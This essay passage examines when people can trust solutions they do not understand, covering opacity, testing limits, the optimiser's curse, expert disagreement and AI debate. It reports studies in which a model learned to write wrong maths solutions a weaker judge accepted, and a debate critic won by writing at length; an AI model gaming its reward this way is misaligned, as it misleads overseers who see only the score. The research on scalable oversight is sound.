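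The effect of unclear responsibility is also mostly conjecture. Davis shared some of the risk with Consolidated, because his royalties depended on how many aircraft it sold, and the P-51's aerodynamicists promised to replace their wing if it failed. A program can't lose money or a reputation, so the engineer who approves its design may expect to take all the blame. That could make engineers more cautious, but the available evidence on blame comes from medicine and is mixed. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants were more lenient towards doctors who had followed an AI's advice to give standard care, but not similarly lenient towards those who had rejected unusual advice and given standard care instead. Engineers may also worry more about their colleagues'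 judgment than the public's.

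## When it is reasonable to accept a solution one does not understand

Scientists don't have to defend where their ideas come from. August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, and chemists accepted it because it explained how benzene behaves. Philosophers call the search for an idea the context of discovery, and the case for believing it the context of justification. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses this distinction to argue that scientists can make well-supported discoveries with neural networks they don't understand.

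His main example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe a knot, a closed loop in space, by its geometry and by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected the two were connected but didn't know how. A team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team found that three geometric quantities mattered most to the predictions and guessed a formula relating them to the signature. They then found knots that violated the formula and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a mathematician can check it without knowing how the network worked.

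Duede's other example is weaker. A neural network predicted the locations of aftershocks much better than the standard theory did, and geophysicists used its predictions to find physical quantities the theory had left out. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a model with only two parameters, so the geophysicists may not have needed an opaque model.

Duede thinks opacity does matter when a network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure. A good record on earlier cases supports such a prediction, but he says this support usually falls short of what a scientific discipline requires. That standard seems right for outputs people use without checking each one, but it is too strict for a single design that engineers can measure. They could justify the claim that the ST5 antenna met its specification by testing the antenna,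 even though nobody could explain its bends.

### Degrees of opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person who doesn't know everything relevant to whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person to know all of this. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the earlier cases well. The gravitational-wave detector with the extra ring stopped being opaque after some months. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is gradually becoming less opaque as mathematicians restate parts of it in familiar terms.

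Knowing how a program was built doesn't necessarily help someone understand its behaviour. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that training a neural network isn't mysterious, since students in a first course often write the procedure themselves. The trained network is still opaque, because nobody can survey everything that determines its behaviour.

### What a test can miss

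Tests cover only the conditions that somebody tried. Suppose ten features of a device's surroundings, such as temperature and vibration, can each be normal or extreme. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. An engineer who tests the device in normal conditions and then with each extreme on its own has run 11 tests and left 1,013 combinations untried. If the engineer understands the device well enough to know that only three of the features affect it, eight tests cover every combination that matters.

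Understanding also helps people notice what a test doesn't measure. The fusion reactor test showed that the plasma stayed stable for two seconds, but it didn't measure the strain on the reactor's coils. The physicists could notice this gap because they knew what the coils were for.

An explanation can satisfy experts and still be false. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Mario Krenn had a clear reason to think that two crystals couldn't produce ten-dimensional entanglement, but he was wrong. So specialists need to test their explanations as well as their designs.

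In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. They think scientists would also want understanding, which they define using the work of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. By this definition, Krenn's group understood their program's entanglement trick once they could extend it by hand. Chemists who got a superb battery material from a program wouldn't understand it unless they could use the principle behind it elsewhere.

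Krenn and colleagues describe three ways a computer could contribute to understanding. It could reveal things that experiments can't reach, inspire people with surprising results, or understand something itself. They found no example of the third. According to *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023), they would require such a system to be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. A fluent explanation wouldn't show that it had done so, since explanations have made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. The expert would have to handle new cases without the machine, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's ideas.

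People who accept a tested solution without understanding it are less able to predict what it will do next. This matters little if they need one antenna for one orbit, but much more if they plan to use the solution in conditions they haven't tested.

### How much a passed test proves

The value of a test also depends on how many bad proposals go into it. Suppose that 2% of odd-looking proposals are sound, and that a test passes 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. Of 100,000 proposals:

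| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Passed one test | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| Passed a second, independent test | 1,805 | 245 | 88% |

A proposal that passes the test once is still more likely to be unsound than sound, even though the test is right 95% of the time, so a specialist can reasonably remain sceptical. Scepticism is much harder to justify after the proposal passes a second time. A failure is more informative than a pass here, because only about one in a thousand of the proposals that fail the first test is sound.

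The second test helps this much only if it is independent, meaning that unsound proposals that passed the first test are no more likely than other unsound proposals to pass the second. Running the same simulator again doesn't meet this condition, because most of the unsound proposals passed due to errors in the simulator, and the second run repeats those errors. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same design, all 6,800 proposals pass again and the probability stays at 28%. If its results vary somewhat, and a tenth of the unsound proposals fail the second run while all the sound ones pass, the probability rises only to about 30%.

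A different simulator is better, but it may share equations or data with the first. A prototype is better still, because it doesn't depend on the equations.

Reviewers can share errors too. If three independent reviewers each performed as well as this test, three approvals would raise the probability from 2% to over 99%. If the reviewers were copies of one AI model that always made the same mistakes, three approvals would raise it only to 28%, the same as one approval. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people who combine many pieces of evidence can be badly overconfident if they misjudge how closely the uncertainties are related, even when each piece is correct.

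### The optimiser's curse

When a search compares many candidates, the best score is also usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this happens even when each candidate's estimate is right on average. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both contribute.

The effect is largest when the options are about equally good, because errors then decide which one is chosen. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler recalculated the effect after finding an error in their simulation, and confirmed that the effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

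The remedy is to discount the scores. If true quality and the simulator's errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations *t* and *e*, the best estimate of how far a design is above average is

(score above average) × *t*² / (*t*² + *e*²).

Specialists therefore have good reason to distrust a strange design with a high score. Engineers have usually checked their simulators against familiar designs, so the errors on unfamiliar ones may be larger. Let *t* be 1. A familiar design that scores 2 above average, with an *e* of 0.5, has an expected quality of 1.6. A strange one that scores 4 above average, with an *e* of 2, has an expected quality of 0.8. The engineer should prefer the familiar design despite its lower score. But if strange designs also vary more in true quality, so that *t* is 2 for them, the strange one has an expected quality of 2.0 and is the better choice. In practice,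 engineers rarely know these numbers well.

The errors so far arise by chance, but a program that keeps learning from its score can also get better at producing errors that raise it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. They used the right answers only to measure progress. Accuracy on new problems rose at first, peaking at about 73%. Then the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, so someone who could see only the score would have thought that training was going well.

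### Which solutions people can check

Some fields offer much better checks than others. The table ranks five kinds of solution, starting with the easiest to check.

| Solution | Usual check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant verifies every step | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Game strategy | Thousands of games | Results against a new kind of opponent |
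| Device | Measurements on a prototype | Wear, rare conditions and unstated requirements |
| Medical treatment | A randomised trial | Effects on other patients or after the trial |
| Long-term policy | Comparison with other places or periods | What would have happened without the policy |

The ranking depends mostly on how quickly, easily and conclusively people can find out that they were wrong. A computer can play tens of thousands of backgammon games to settle one opening move. A medical trial needs about 13,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. A government that adopts a machine-designed pension system may wait thirty years for the results, and it can't rerun those years under the old system to compare.

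Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, draw a related distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, which don't. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph even though they struggle to define what one looks like. Fuzzy tasks become difficult when human judgement is also systematically flawed. In most fields, later experiments gradually expose such misjudgements, but this works only if people can survive being wrong the first time. People therefore need a stronger case before they accept a solution in a field where checks are poor and failures are very harmful.

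### Whether checking is easier than creating

Many plans for supervising very capable AI assume that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI (research on making AI systems do what people intend), argued in 2022 that this is generally true. In mathematics, for example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large primes are the factors of a number by multiplying them, but finding them may take far longer. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture eluded mathematicians for decades but takes a few minutes to check.

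These problems are special because a short piece of evidence settles them. No single observation can confirm that a design has no serious flaw, though finding one would refute the claim. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. A programmer can write a program so that others can check it, but a search that optimises only for a score won't necessarily produce one that they can check.

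Checking also changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 arithmetic errors and 100 subtle errors in experimental design, and a reviewer catches 90% of the arithmetic errors and 20% of the design errors. That leaves 10 arithmetic errors and 80 design errors, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors are the kind the reviewer usually misses. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI-generated research, because training on human approval pushes a system towards errors that people miss.

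They also expect mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In their example, an AI agent writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and puts the word "scheming" in the test's file name, where the model under test can read it.

How much easier it is to check a solution than to create one depends on the field. Checking is much easier for a factorisation and perhaps for most formal proofs. Checking a research plan or a safety assessment may require most of the thinking that went into producing it.

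### When experts disagree about what is good

Research proposals are a useful test of this, because AI systems can already produce many of them and specialists have to decide which deserve time and money. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

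At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and was strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs where such a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Even for these unusually clear cases, they estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer only 77% of the time.

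The exact figure depends on the method. The researchers who scored one proposal often hadn't scored the other, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from other researchers and compared the two. They also report 83% agreement for pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

Agreement between experts is only indirect evidence of accuracy. If each pair had a right answer and two equally good experts made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement about 62%. If the experts shared a mistaken assumption, they could agree much more often and still be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

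Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More often, researchers expected different things to work (23%) or differed over how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality (21%). A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Real reviewers might do better with more time, though it wouldn't necessarily resolve a difference in values.

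Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the AI models tested in August 2026, matching the experts' preferred answer 60% of the time. Most of the others did about as well as chance. So for this kind of work, these models could write proposals faster than people could reliably rank them, but weren't yet good enough to do the ranking themselves.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone might still recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

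*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who weren't experts in the subjects debated. They chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve in another group, where a single AI argued for one of the answers.

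The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not high when guessing gives 50%. With only about 90 judges in the debate group, the result isn't clearly better than guessing. These judges also started below 50%, which left more room for improvement than in the other group. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%, by combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate did not help.

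Reading debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could have been due to chance. Panels of identical models that had to reach a consensus became less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference.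 Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern resembles what happened with the lung radiologists, who benefited from a program's marks because they could investigate them.

Debate can also make a score harder to exploit. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their training and rewarded it for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without the critic and 77% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. But without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer criticisms. The researchers could see this problem because they had the correct answers, and they fixed it by penalising criticisms that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words. Such a limit can leave too little room to explain a complicated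 error.

In Carro's and Kenton's experiments, the same model argued both sides. If that model is wrong about something, both sides may leave the error unchallenged, however long they argue. Bowkis and colleagues consider such shared errors one of the main unsolved problems with using debate to supervise AI research. In that setting, a judge would have to combine many related findings into one assessment of whether a system is safe.
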